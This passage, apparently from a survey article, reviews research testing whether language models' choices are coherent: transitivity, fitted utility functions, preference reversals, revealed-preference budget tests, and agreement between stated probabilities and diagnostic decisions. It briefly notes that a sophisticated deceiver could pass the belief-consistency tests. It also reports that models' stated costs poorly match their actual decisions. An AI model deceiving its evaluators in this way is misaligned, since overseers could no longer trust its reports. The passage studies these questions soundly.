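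Another option is to have the judge score each answer separately instead of comparing pairs. Fixed scores can't form a cycle, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found negligible intransitivity with score-based methods. Transitive scores aren't necessarily good, though, since a judge that scored answers by length would also be transitive.

### What a pass shows

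A model can pass a transitivity test because the choices were easy. If one gamble offers both a better chance and a larger prize than another, almost any way of choosing will favour it. One of Song and colleagues' sets includes a 12/24 chance of $4.50, an 11/24 chance of $4.00 and a 10/24 chance of $4.24, so the first gamble is better than the other two on both counts. Ranking such gambles consistently mostly shows that the model can tell them apart. The results for GPT-4-Turbo as a judge fit this, with cycles twice as common among similar competitors as among clearly unequal ones.

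*Testing Transitivity*, a paper on experiments with people, describes a more demanding design, in which the researcher starts from a rival theory and picks options for which it predicts a cycle. The psychologist Amos Tversky chose gambles like those in the Llama study this way. Suppose someone takes the larger prize unless the chances of winning differ by more than 3/24, in which case they take the better chance. If the gambles run from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, this person prefers the larger prize in every pair of neighbours. But the first and last gambles differ by 4/24, so they prefer the last, which completes a cycle.

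Transitive choices among these gambles are evidence against that rule, but they don't show how the model chose. A model that multiplies each prize by its chance of winning will rank the $4.00 gamble first, and one that looks only at the prize will rank the $5.00 gamble first, but both will choose transitively. Rules that describe how people choose may also be the wrong alternatives to test in a language model. Position bias is a more obvious threat, and a test can guard against it by randomising which option comes first in each pair and analysing the two orders separately.

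A consistent ranking based on pairwise choices may also fail to predict choices from longer lists. For example, a model that prefers a train to a flight might pick the flight when a bus is added to the list. Upadhyay's *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?* therefore tests film recommendations from four open models for transitivity and for three other conditions on how choices should change when options are added or removed.

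## Fitted utility functions and their stress tests

A list of 500 options has 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about repeatedly. Researchers can instead fit a utility function to some of a model's choices and check how well it predicts the others. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and concluded that large models have coherent value systems. Their options ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, while earlier experiments had used narrow tasks such as splitting a budget.

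### From choices to utilities

The method has six steps:

1. Write short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or a 10% fall in global poverty.
2. Show the model two outcomes as options A and B, ask which implied state of the world it would prefer, and allow only "A" or "B" as an answer.
3. Ask ten times in each order, usually at a temperature of 1, and record how many of the 20 answers favour each outcome.
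4. Begin with random pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, and fit utilities to the answers. Then add pairs whose utilities look similar so far and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons. Refit and repeat.
5. Use Thurstone's model for each fit, so that every outcome gets an average utility and a standard deviation.
6. Predict the model's majority choices on pairs that the fit didn't use, and count how many predictions are right.

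For N outcomes, the default is 2N log₂ N pairs. With 500 outcomes, that is about 9,000 pairs, or 7% of all possible pairs, and about 180,000 answers per model.

A fitted utility function predicts choices between options the model was never asked to compare. Suppose a model picks the train over the flight 80% of the time and the flight over the bus 80% of the time. If every utility has a standard deviation of 1, the average utilities in each pair must be 1.19 apart. The train and the bus are then 2.38 apart, so the fit predicts that the model will pick the train over the bus about 95% of the time. If the model mostly picks the bus, the prediction counts as an error.

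The utilities for GPT-4o predicted 92.0% of its choices on unused pairs, Mazeika and colleagues report, against 50.3% for a simulated model that answers at random. GPT-4o was also decisive. On average, 90.3% of its answers to a pair went to the more popular option, compared with 58.7% for the random model. (The random figure is above 50% because 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly.)

More capable models had more orderly preferences. Across the 23 models, the accuracy of the fitted utilities correlated at .76 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Decisiveness also rose with MMLU scores. The probability that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% for the largest models.

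### What a good fit establishes

The fitted averages are numbers, so they can't form a cycle even if the model's choices do. Being able to fit a utility function is therefore no evidence that the choices are transitive. The evidence is how accurately the fitted function predicts the choices, since any ranking gets at least one choice in a cycle wrong. For GPT-4o the accuracy is 92%, which shows that most of its choices fit one ranking.

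A utility function can predict a model's preferences with high accuracy even when many similar options form cycles. For example, a model might perfectly rank 100 groups of three outcomes but have cyclic preferences within every group. A utility function could then predict all but 100 of the 44,850 pairs, or 99.8%, even though every outcome belongs to a cycle. Sampling three outcomes at random would find a cycle about once in 45,000 attempts. Choosing close pairs on purpose, as in step 4, helps only a little, because accuracy could still be 98% even if the roughly 4,900 selected pairs included all 300 within-group pairs.

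A good fit also doesn't show what produces the ranking. A utility function would closely fit the choices of a model that rated how pleasant each piece of news sounds and chose the more pleasant one. Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence that large models compute a separate score for each outcome. They trained a linear predictor to estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity while it processed that outcome alone. These estimates predicted a small Llama model's choices with near-chance accuracy, but predicted Llama 3.3 70B's choices almost as well as the ordinary fit did. Separate scores would explain why the choices are mostly transitive, but they could just as well measure how pleasant the news sounds.

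### Tests of expected utility

Expected utility theory also constrains the spacing of the utilities, since a gamble's utility should be the average of its outcomes' utilities. To test this, Mazeika and colleagues added gambles to the list, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and used the model's choices to fit a utility to each. If getting $100 had a utility of 1 and getting nothing had a utility of −1, the gamble's utility should be 0, and a fitted utility of 0.4 would be an error of 0.4.

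More capable models had a smaller average error, with a correlation of −.87 between error and MMLU score. A second test used uncertain events without stated probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should be an average over the possible candidates. The correlation in this test was weaker, at −.68.

These correlations show improvement, but they don't show that any model maximises expected utility. The scale of the fitted utilities is also a problem, because Thurstone's model places two outcomes far apart when a language model's choice between them rarely varies. If GPT-4o always picks the train over the flight, a gap of 5 and a gap of 50 explain its choices equally well. Having 500 outcomes helps, because there are usually others in between for which its choices do vary. But expected utility depends on how much risk a model would take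 to get the better outcome, and the consistency of its choices doesn't measure that.

Another test used open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. A critic objected that such a question is obviously hypothetical, and that a model might act differently in a real fire. Mazeika replied that the experiment is a valid first look at whether models use their utilities to decide. Both points seem right, and the 60% figure covers only models' answers to questions of this kind.

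### Order effects and indifference

GPT-4o sometimes answered "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same with "B". Critics took this as a sign that some apparent preferences were weak or came from the layout of the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues reply that a model expresses indifference by repeating the same letter when the prompt doesn't allow a tie. When they offered GPT-4o $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" in both orders. In both orders, it chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging over the two orders treats a repeated letter as a tie, and this made the utilities more accurate for a wide range of models.

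The reply defends averaging well, but it doesn't establish indifference, because a bias towards "A" would also decide close comparisons but not those where the model has a strong preference. Changing the offer slightly could distinguish the two explanations. If GPT-4o is indifferent between $3,000 and the car, and prefers more money to less, it should take $3,100 over the car in both orders. If it keeps answering "A" in both orders at $3,100, $3,500 and $4,000, it can't be indifferent between the car and every one of those amounts. It would then have either a gap in its preferences or a bias that hides them.

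### What an outcome implies

A more serious objection concerns what the utilities are utilities of. Mazeika and colleagues used them to calculate exchange rates between human lives. For each country, they fitted a curve to the utility of N people being saved:

U(N) = a × ln N + b

The fitted utilities show how many people from one country have the same utility as one person from another. For GPT-4o, the ratio was about ten Americans to one Japanese person.

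The logarithm makes such ratios very sensitive to small differences in utility. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of their difference in b divided by a. With a at .5, a difference of .35 in utility gives a rate of 2 to 1, and a difference of 1.15 gives 10 to 1. A slight shift in the utilities, whether from the wording or something else, can therefore change the rate a lot.

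A critic who reran parts of the experiment argued that the prompt presents two observations and has the model choose which implied state of the world is better, not which lives are worth more. Suppose one observation is that a Nigerian with malaria has been saved, and the other that an American with malaria has been saved. Malaria is rare in the United States, so the second might mean there is an outbreak. Someone who values the two lives equally could reasonably prefer to hear the first.

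Mazeika answered that the prompt was meant to compare states of the world, and that the actual questions mentioned terminal illness, which is common everywhere. He still considers it fair to describe the results as valuing lives in one country above lives in another. The critic disagreed and reported that the gaps between countries shrank greatly when the prompt made clear that only one group could be saved. They didn't resolve the dispute. If the critic's result holds up, the fitted utilities summarise answers to one prompt well but are a poor guide to how the model would allocate a scarce treatment.

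Mazeika and colleagues also tried translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, relabelling the options and putting the question after a long coding task. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed similar in each case, so formatting is unlikely to have produced the rankings. However, all these changes keep the meaning of the outcomes the same, so they can't resolve an objection about meaning.

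The critic also noticed obvious mistakes in the fitted utilities, such as $10 ranked above $10,000. The model had never compared those two amounts directly, so the mistake came from the fit. Mazeika replied that noisy data make some errors unavoidable and that the fit often ranks dollar amounts correctly when it uses every pair. He added that the fitted numbers are utilities that explain a model's preferences well, not "the" utilities of the model. His position is sensible, but it means that the utility of a single outcome, or the order of two similar ones, is weak evidence of what the model prefers.

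### Varying one property

Dollar amounts make a good check because the right order is obvious. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, extended this check to outcomes without numbers. Suppose a model prefers A to B, and A+ is A with more of what makes A good. Except in unusual cases, the model should then prefer A+ to B. If it prefers A+ to A, A to B, and B to A+, its preferences form a cycle.

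The researchers started with outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and left out those with no clear direction of improvement, such as jobs and video games. For each remaining outcome, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse versions and three better ones, making a ladder of seven. One ladder covers ten minutes of human happiness, from a faint flicker of contentment through ordinary happiness to happiness more intense than anything the person has ever felt. Human reviewers flagged 35 ladders for revision. The researchers then dropped every ladder that GPT-5.5 failed to put in the intended order, along with any that failed two other checks, and kept 100.

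Next, they compared all seven versions with each of 30 fixed outcomes, ten times in each order at a temperature of 0. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each made up of seven choice probabilities. A curve passes if the probability of choosing the ladder's outcome never falls as the outcome improves. The table shows the share of curves that passed:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
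| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | – |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | – |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mistral Small | – | 59.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1% | – |

The average was 59.5%. But when choosing between two versions from the same ladder, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time. They could tell which version was better, but this didn't carry over to comparisons with anything else. In an example from the slides for *Incoherent Values?*, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between human happiness and saving an alligator from death. It became less likely to choose happiness when the happiness increased from mild to ordinary, and again when it increased from matching the best moment of someone's life to exceeding it.

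#### Dips and cycles

A curve can fail without containing a cycle of majority choices. Suppose a model always picks A+ over A, picks A over B 80% of the time, and picks A+ over B 70% of the time. The curve has a dip, but the majority choices still rank A+ first, A second and B third. Only a dip that crosses 50% creates a majority cycle, so at most the 40.5% of curves that failed contain one.

Even a small dip is inconsistent with the other account of transitive choice, in which the model draws a ranking for each choice. If A+ is above A in every ranking, then every ranking that puts A above B also puts A+ above B, so A+ must beat B at least as often as A does. In the example, the choice probabilities around the cycle sum to 1 + .8 + .3 = 2.1, which exceeds the limit of 2 set by the triangle inequality.

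The pass rate also depends on the length of the ladder, because a single dip in six steps is enough to fail. If the steps were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that the probability held steady or rose on about 92% of them. This makes the result easier to reconcile with the low cycle rates in *Utility Engineering*, as does the ladders' use of closely related options, where cycles are most likely.

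#### High scores for flat curves

A model can also pass if its choices don't depend on the differences between versions. A curve that stays at 0, .5 or 1 never falls, so a model that always answers "A" would get a perfect score. This may explain part of Claude Opus 4.6's lead over most of the other models. Ajayi and colleagues describe its average curves as notably flat, and a statistical test found a trend in only 58.0% of its curves with reasoning on, the lowest share of any setup. GPT-5.4 Nano with reasoning off had the second-lowest pass rate but showed a trend in 86.1% of its curves, which means it responded to the improvements, though not consistently.

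The very low score of GLM-4.5 Base may exaggerate its incoherence for a related reason. This model was trained only to predict text, and the researchers read its choices from token probabilities. As with the moral rankings, even a tiny discrepancy between exact probabilities counts as a failure. With 20 sampled answers, by contrast, a nearly flat curve could come out perfectly flat and pass. The closest curve without reversals fitted this model's probabilities very well (R² = .964), which suggests that most of the dips were small.

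#### Prediction without a consistent order

Ajayi and colleagues also ran a version of the held-out test. They fitted a simple formula to 80% of the comparisons and used it to predict the rest from an outcome's position on its ladder and the outcome it was compared with. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder's outcome and one in which it didn't, the formula gave the first a higher probability 91.8% of the time. When they shuffled the positions, this fell to 66.4%. Position on the ladder therefore predicts choices well, even for models that often get the order wrong. For GLM-4.5 Base, position helped on 99% of ladders, although only 10.1% of its curves passed. This is direct evidence that good predictions on unseen pairs don't rule out contradictions between similar options.

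#### Model size and reasoning

Larger models were not clearly more coherent on this test. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning on or off, and two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, did about as well as GPT-5.4 with reasoning on. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, may make the small model more coherent.

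Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models, by 17 to 33 percentage points. The evidence from other developers' models is much weaker. Opus gained four points, Nemotron gained two, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid lost nine. It is safer to conclude that reasoning helps the GPT-5.4 family than that it helps models in general.

The pass rate also varied by topic. It averaged 38% for personal freedom and 68% for life and species with reasoning off, and 39% and 89% with reasoning on. The researchers think models may be reproducing disagreements in their training data about contested topics. But there were only three ladders on personal freedom, four on life and species, and one on religion, so the differences may come from a few problematic ladders.

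### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

All of these experiments used forced choices, but a model can also contradict itself when asked about the same options in two different ways. Psychologists have studied this in people since the 1970s and call it preference reversal. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) describes the usual experiment, in which people choose between a gamble with a high chance of a moderate prize and one with a low chance of a high prize, and also put a value on each. For example, the safer gamble might be an 80% chance of $10 and the riskier one a 20% chance of $40, both worth $8 on average. A typical reversal is to choose the safer gamble but ask a higher price for the riskier one.

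A preregistered 2026 experiment tested four models for this: Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of gambles, plus eight pairs in which one gamble was simply better. For each pair, the models answered three questions in separate chats: which gamble they preferred, what they would sell the safer one for, and what they would sell the riskier one for. The experiment asked each question ten times in each of three formats, at each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings, for a total of 25,920 answers.

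Let c be the share of choices that go to the safer gamble, and v the probability that its price is the higher of the two, with ties counted as half. Then

disagreement = c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

If a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time (c = .8) but prices it higher only 35% of the time (v = .35), the disagreement is .8 × .65 + .2 × .35 = .59. Some disagreement is unavoidable when answers vary at random. With c and v both at .5, the formula gives .5, although the choices and prices favour neither gamble. The experiment therefore also measured the smallest disagreement possible under any pairing of choices with prices, which is the difference between c and v, or .45 in the example.

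Here are the averages for the main format:

| | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Total disagreement | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chooses safer, prices riskier higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chooses riskier, prices safer higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Least possible disagreement | 34.2% | 27.1% |

Random variation can't explain most of this. The reversal typical of humans was at least four times as common as the opposite one, and the minimum possible disagreement was far above zero. The models gave mostly consistent answers when one gamble was simply better, so they weren't generally bad at comparing gambles. The inconsistency arose when one gamble had the better chance of winning and the other had the bigger prize.

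Disagreement fell in all four models at the highest reasoning setting, most for Claude and least for GPT-5.5. More than half of the drop was in random disagreement. The gap between total disagreement and the least possible disagreement shrank by 10.6 points, from 14.2 to 3.6, while the least possible disagreement fell by 7.1. Reasoning made the answers steadier, but most of the systematic conflict between choosing and pricing remained. The setting may also change other things, such as the length of the answer, so reasoning might not be the only cause. The write-up is preliminary, and nobody appears to have replicated it.

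#### How two transitive rankings can conflict

Neither procedure needs to produce a cycle for this to happen. Suppose a model chooses between gambles by the chance of winning, but the size of the prize has more influence on its prices:

| Gamble | Rank when choosing | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of $10 | 1 | $7 |
| 50% chance of $16 | 2 | $8 |
| 20% chance of $40 | 3 | $9 |

Both rankings are transitive because each uses one fixed number per gamble, but they are exact opposites. A test that used only choices or only prices would find a utility function that fits perfectly.

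Combining the prices with the choices produces a cycle. A model that prices the safest gamble at $7 and the riskiest at $9 should prefer $8 in cash to the safest, and the riskiest to $8. Yet when it chooses between the two gambles, it prefers the safest. If the model would also buy gambles at the prices it states, a trader could sell it the riskiest gamble for $9, swap that for the safest one, and buy the safest one back for $7. The model would end up with no gamble and $2 less.

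One explanation is that asking for a price draws attention to the prize, since both are in dollars. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) reports a result in people that fits this explanation. When they valued lotteries in money, they gave higher values to the riskier ones on average. When they instead stated what chance of winning $24 would be equally good, they gave higher values to the safer ones, and the overall reversal disappeared. Trying the same switch on language models would help test the explanation. Another possibility is that the models learned the pattern from descriptions of the human experiments in their training data, which researchers could check with less familiar gambles.

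A utility function fitted to a model's choices may therefore poorly predict the prices the model assigns. If a company uses one model both to recommend deals and to set bids for them, it has to check that the recommendations and bids agree with each other, because each set can look consistent on its own.

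## Tests that combine beliefs with choices

A model can state coherent probabilities and rank options transitively without acting on those probabilities. Suppose it gives rain a probability of .7 and no rain .3, and always prefers more money to less, but chooses €10 if it stays dry over €10 if it rains. Its probabilities sum to 1 and its choices needn't contain a cycle, so it could pass separate tests of coherence and transitivity. Finding the fault requires comparing its stated probabilities with its choice.

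That comparison is difficult because a choice depends on both beliefs and preferences. A doctor who orders a scan may think a disease is likely, or may think it is unlikely but terrible to miss. Tests with known goods and prices avoid this problem because they leave beliefs out.

### Choices from a budget

If a shopper buys one basket when another was affordable, economists infer that the shopper likes the first at least as much. Andrews suggests testing models this way: give the model a role, a budget and some prices, ask it to divide the money between goods, and repeat with different prices. Here is a made-up example with two goods:

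| | Apple | Loaf | Basket chosen | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | €1 | €2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | €10 | €8 |
| Week 2 | €2 | €1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | €10 | €8 |

Each week the model could have bought the other week's basket and kept €2, so it seems to prefer the week 1 basket in week 1 and the week 2 basket in week 2. These choices violate the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). Under GARP, if choices reveal a preference for basket x over basket y, directly or through a chain of other baskets, the model must never choose y at prices where x costs strictly less than y.

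Afriat's theorem, from 1967, states that choices satisfy GARP if and only if some utility function explains all of them. The function can always be continuous, increasing and concave, which means that a mixture of two baskets is worth at least the average of their utilities. To find out whether one exists, a researcher looks for a utility u for each chosen basket and a positive number λ for each round, roughly the value of an extra euro, such that for every chosen basket x and every other basket y

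u(y) − u(x) ≤ λ × (cost of y − cost of x), at the prices where the model chose x

In the example, week 1 requires the second basket's utility to be lower than the first's by at least 2λ. Week 2 requires the reverse, so no such numbers exist.

Afriat's efficiency index measures how bad a violation is, with a score of 1 for consistent choices. A basket counts as affordable only if it costs at most a fraction e of what the model spent, and the index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. Each rejected basket above cost 80% of the money spent, so the index is 0.8.

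Inconsistent choices can score 1 too. Suppose the model buys 4 apples and 3 loaves in week 2, for €11. That basket would have cost exactly €10 in week 1, and the week 1 basket would have cost €8 in week 2, so the choices still violate GARP. But any e below 1 removes the week 1 comparison, so the index is 1. Andrews proves that such ties have probability zero if the researcher draws prices at random from a continuous range, the model spends its whole budget, and each choice depends only on that round's prices and budget.

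In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budget tasks about risk, time, sharing money and food. According to Andrews, its average index was above .997 in all four areas, higher than people's scores in comparable experiments. He adds that the tasks had only two goods and relatively few budgets. A model could score exactly 1 just by always spending half its money on each good, because someone whose utility is the product of the two quantities would do the same.

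The score also depends on the prompt. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which telling a model to act as a specialist, such as a biotechnology expert or an economist, substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. A model that scores near-perfectly as a plain assistant may therefore score much lower in a specialist role.

### The axioms of expected utility

When outcomes are uncertain, the standard test is whether choices between gambles fit expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that they do if and only if they satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if someone prefers the train to the flight and the flight to the bus, they find some gamble between the train and the bus exactly as good as the flight. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change their order,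 so someone who prefers the train to the flight should also prefer a coin toss between train and bus to a coin toss between flight and bus.

Tak and colleagues tested these axioms and found fewer violations in models that reasoned more. Andrews reports that they also found ambiguity aversion, a preference for known risks over unknown ones.

An agent that is averse to ambiguity can state coherent probabilities yet make choices that no coherent probabilities would explain. Suppose one bag holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. If the agent wins €10 for drawing red, it picks the known bag, which suggests that it puts the probability of red in the unknown bag below .5. If it wins for drawing black, it picks the known bag again, which suggests a probability below .5 for black too, so the two would sum to less than 1. Yet when asked, the same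 agent might give .5 for each colour, which is coherent. Andrews notes that some people consider this caution desirable in a system that faces real uncertainty, so a violation here isn't necessarily a defect.

### Stated probabilities and diagnoses

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares models' stated probabilities with their decisions about patients. The tasks covered structural heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in small children. The heart and diabetes cases came from real records, and the children's cases came from statistical models that a paediatric expert had built. The researchers tested GPT-5 at its minimal and high reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task, with five repetitions.

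In one chat, the model gave the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it saw the same evidence and chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The prompt didn't say how bad each kind of mistake would be, and the researchers didn't assume any particular preferences. They asked whether any agent that believed the stated probabilities and gave weight to expected utility could have made these choices, even if it chose partly at random.

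#### Whether the number leaves something out

If a model's stated probability that a patient is ill is the belief behind its decision, that probability should reflect everything the model has inferred about whether the patient is ill. Once we know the probability, we should learn nothing more about the patient's true condition from the decision.

Suppose a model assigns each of 100 patients a .3 probability of having a disease, then diagnoses it in 50 of them and rules it out in the other 50. If 30% of each group are ill, the decisions add no information. But if 45% of the diagnosed patients and 15% of the others are ill, the model has used evidence that its stated probability doesn't reflect. No preferences about errors could explain this difference, because the stated probability was the same for all 100 patients. This argument assumes that preferences depend only on the decision and the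 patient's true condition. Without that assumption, one could explain any pattern by supposing that the model prefers particular diagnoses for particular patients.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. To see how much information was missing, the researchers predicted each patient's condition from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together. The table shows how much the decision reduced the squared error of the prediction:

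| | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | 30.1% |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. This conclusion is fair for fever and diabetes, but hard to reconcile with the results for heart disease, where the decisions of GPT-5 and DeepSeek added a good deal.

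Rounding may explain part of the missing information. If a model acts on .27 for one patient and .33 for another but writes .3 for both, its decisions will distinguish between patients who have the same stated probability. Random variation in the stated number would have a similar effect. The researchers got the same result after recalibrating the probabilities, but recalibration can't recover a distinction that rounding has removed. Whether the cause is rounding or random variation, someone who sees only the stated number lacks information that affects the decision.

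#### Whether choices follow the number

A model could pass that test by stating random numbers and making random decisions. So the researchers also checked whether decisions moved in a sensible direction as the stated probability rose. For each action a, let d(a) be its utility if the patient is ill minus its utility if the patient is healthy. When a higher stated probability replaces a lower one, the average

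Σ P(a | stated probability) × d(a)

must not fall. Nobody knows the model's values of d, so the test looks for any values that would work, except making them all equal. With only two actions, a model that diagnosed illness in 10% of low-probability cases, 50% of medium ones and 20% of high ones would fail, because no values make that pattern rise or fall steadily.

The models did better on this test. In nine of the 16 combinations, decisions clearly moved with the stated probability. Six more were compatible with the weaker requirement that decisions never move in the opposite direction from the probability. Only Llama on fever clearly violated that requirement. The stated probabilities are therefore related to the decisions, though they don't capture everything the decisions depend on.

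Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both tests if and only if some agent of this roughly rational kind could hold the stated beliefs and behave identically. They caution that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

They also tested whether the stated probabilities obeyed the law of total probability, using an extra fact about the patient that the prompt could reveal or withhold. The language models' errors were typically much larger than those of a statistical model trained on the true probabilities, and language models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one. Testing whether a model's probabilities are coherent is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they guide its choices, and vice versa.

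*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested a different kind of decision and got a more favourable result. It had models decide whether to take on paid tasks, and found their decisions approximately rational given the chances of success they reported. The utility functions inferred from those decisions all increased with profit, as they should. This is compatible with the less favourable result, because decisions can mostly follow a stated probability while those that depart from it still carry extra information. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) applies such tests to kidney disease screening, the hidden-role game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments.

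### Working out the costs behind a decision

If we accept the stated probabilities as rough beliefs, we can use them to estimate a model's preferences. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this with the same models and diagnosis tasks. They assumed that a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral each have a fixed cost. If p is the probability of illness, the expected costs are:

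- diagnose illness: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
- rule it out: p × cost of a missed illness
- defer: cost of deferring

For example, suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and .5 for a deferral. To minimize the expected penalty, the model should rule out illness when its probability, p, is below .125, defer when p is between .125 and .5, and diagnose illness when p is above .5. The researchers started from the observed decisions and found the penalties that made them most likely under a softmax rule. Only the ratios between penalties are meaningful, because their overall scale can't be separated from how randomly the model chooses.

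They then counted how often the cheapest action matched what the model did. They also asked each model what costs it would use, and repeated the decisions with a probability of illness written into the prompt:

| Share of decisions matched | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, high | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs the model reported | 24.2% | 58.0% | 41.2% | 54.8% |
| Costs fitted to its decisions | 82.2% | 74.6% | 73.1% | 61.3% |
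| Fitted, its own stated probability in the prompt | 86.9% | 100.0% | 94.5% | 85.0% |
| Fitted, true probability in the prompt | 89.8% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 90.6% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to match these decisions, but the 58-point gap for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning is still too large to dismiss. In their self-reports, models typically exaggerated how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm. For Llama, the fitted costs did little better than the reported ones. A high match is also weaker evidence when a model defers almost every time, as some did with the original prompt, because a rule that always predicts deferral would match most of those decisions.

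The third row is the most informative. When the prompt included the probability a model had already stated, the models deferred less often and followed a consistent rule much more closely. They had produced that probability from the same evidence, so reading it should not have helped if they were already acting on it. The most likely explanation is that the stated probability didn't fully guide their decisions until it appeared in the prompt.

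Beliefs and costs were also hard to change separately. If they were separate, supplying the true probability should correct the belief without changing the costs. Yamin and colleagues used this assumption to predict how much supplying it would reduce the harm from bad decisions, but the correlation with the actual reduction was −.26. When they allowed the costs to change as well, the correlation rose to .75. The first prediction clearly failed, although the second had an advantage because it used costs fitted to the new decisions.

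Telling a model which costs to use usually moved its fitted ratios towards the requested ones, but the ratios moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 at high reasoning and 25% at minimal reasoning. DeepSeek's ratios moved the wrong way most often.

#### Whether mentioning costs changes the probability

The chance that a patient is ill doesn't depend on how bad it would be to miss the illness, so mentioning the consequences shouldn't change a model's probability. The evidence on this is incomplete. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, the researchers told models that they would be scored by squared error, which rewards honest probabilities, but didn't mention clinical consequences. GPT-5's and DeepSeek's answers changed about as much as they did between repeated runs of the ordinary prompt, while Llama's changed substantially more.

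The later study did state clinical costs while asking for probabilities, and the costs fitted with those probabilities were very similar to the original ones. This is weak evidence that the probabilities stayed the same, because the fit isn't sensitive to moderate errors. Random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the median cost ratios by at most 2.5%. The probabilities from the plain prompt also did better on the tests of whether a stated probability works as a belief, which is a good reason to ask for probabilities without mentioning costs.

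### Risk preferences from a single token

Researchers can avoid relying on a model's stated beliefs by putting the risks in the prompt. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between investments, each with a given expected return and standard deviation, and to answer with one letter.

They point out that such a choice is exactly a conditional logit model, which economists have used since the 1970s to study choices such as how people travel. In that model, each option has a systematic utility plus a random shock drawn from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and the agent takes the option with the highest total. The choice probabilities are then a softmax of the systematic utilities. A language model's next token also follows a softmax, so sampling it is equivalent to adding a Gumbel shock, scaled by the temperature,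 to every logit and picking the largest. Economists have to estimate people's utilities from their choices, but they can read an open model's logits directly.

As with Luce's rule, the equivalence doesn't guarantee that an investment has the same utility in every prompt.

#### How risk averse the models are

Buchanan and Foster assumed that an investment with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, has the utility

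V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

A positive β means risk aversion. The estimates of β came from how the difference between the two logits changed with the returns and risks, and, for closed models, from repeated samples. β was positive for all 12 models, and nearly four times as high for the most risk-averse model as for the least.

For example, if option A offers 6% with a standard deviation of 10% and option B offers 12% with a standard deviation of 30%, B scores higher under the formula when β is below .0066, and A scores higher when β is above it. Qwen 3 8B, with a β of .0031, should therefore choose B, the riskier option, and Ministral 3 8B, with a β of .0114, should choose A.

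However, the estimates depend on the wording. Buchanan and Foster gave the seven open models the same investments in a compact table and in slightly different sentences:

| Estimated β | Original prompt | Compact table | Reworded sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | .0114 | .0043 | .0043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .0091 | .0002 | .0058 |
| Gemma 2 9B | .0079 | .0065 | .0051 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .0048 | .0050 | .0032 |
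| Gemma 4 31B | .0045 | .0044 | .0050 |
| Qwen 3 14B | .0033 | .0039 | .0021 |
| Qwen 3 8B | .0031 | .0033 | .0036 |

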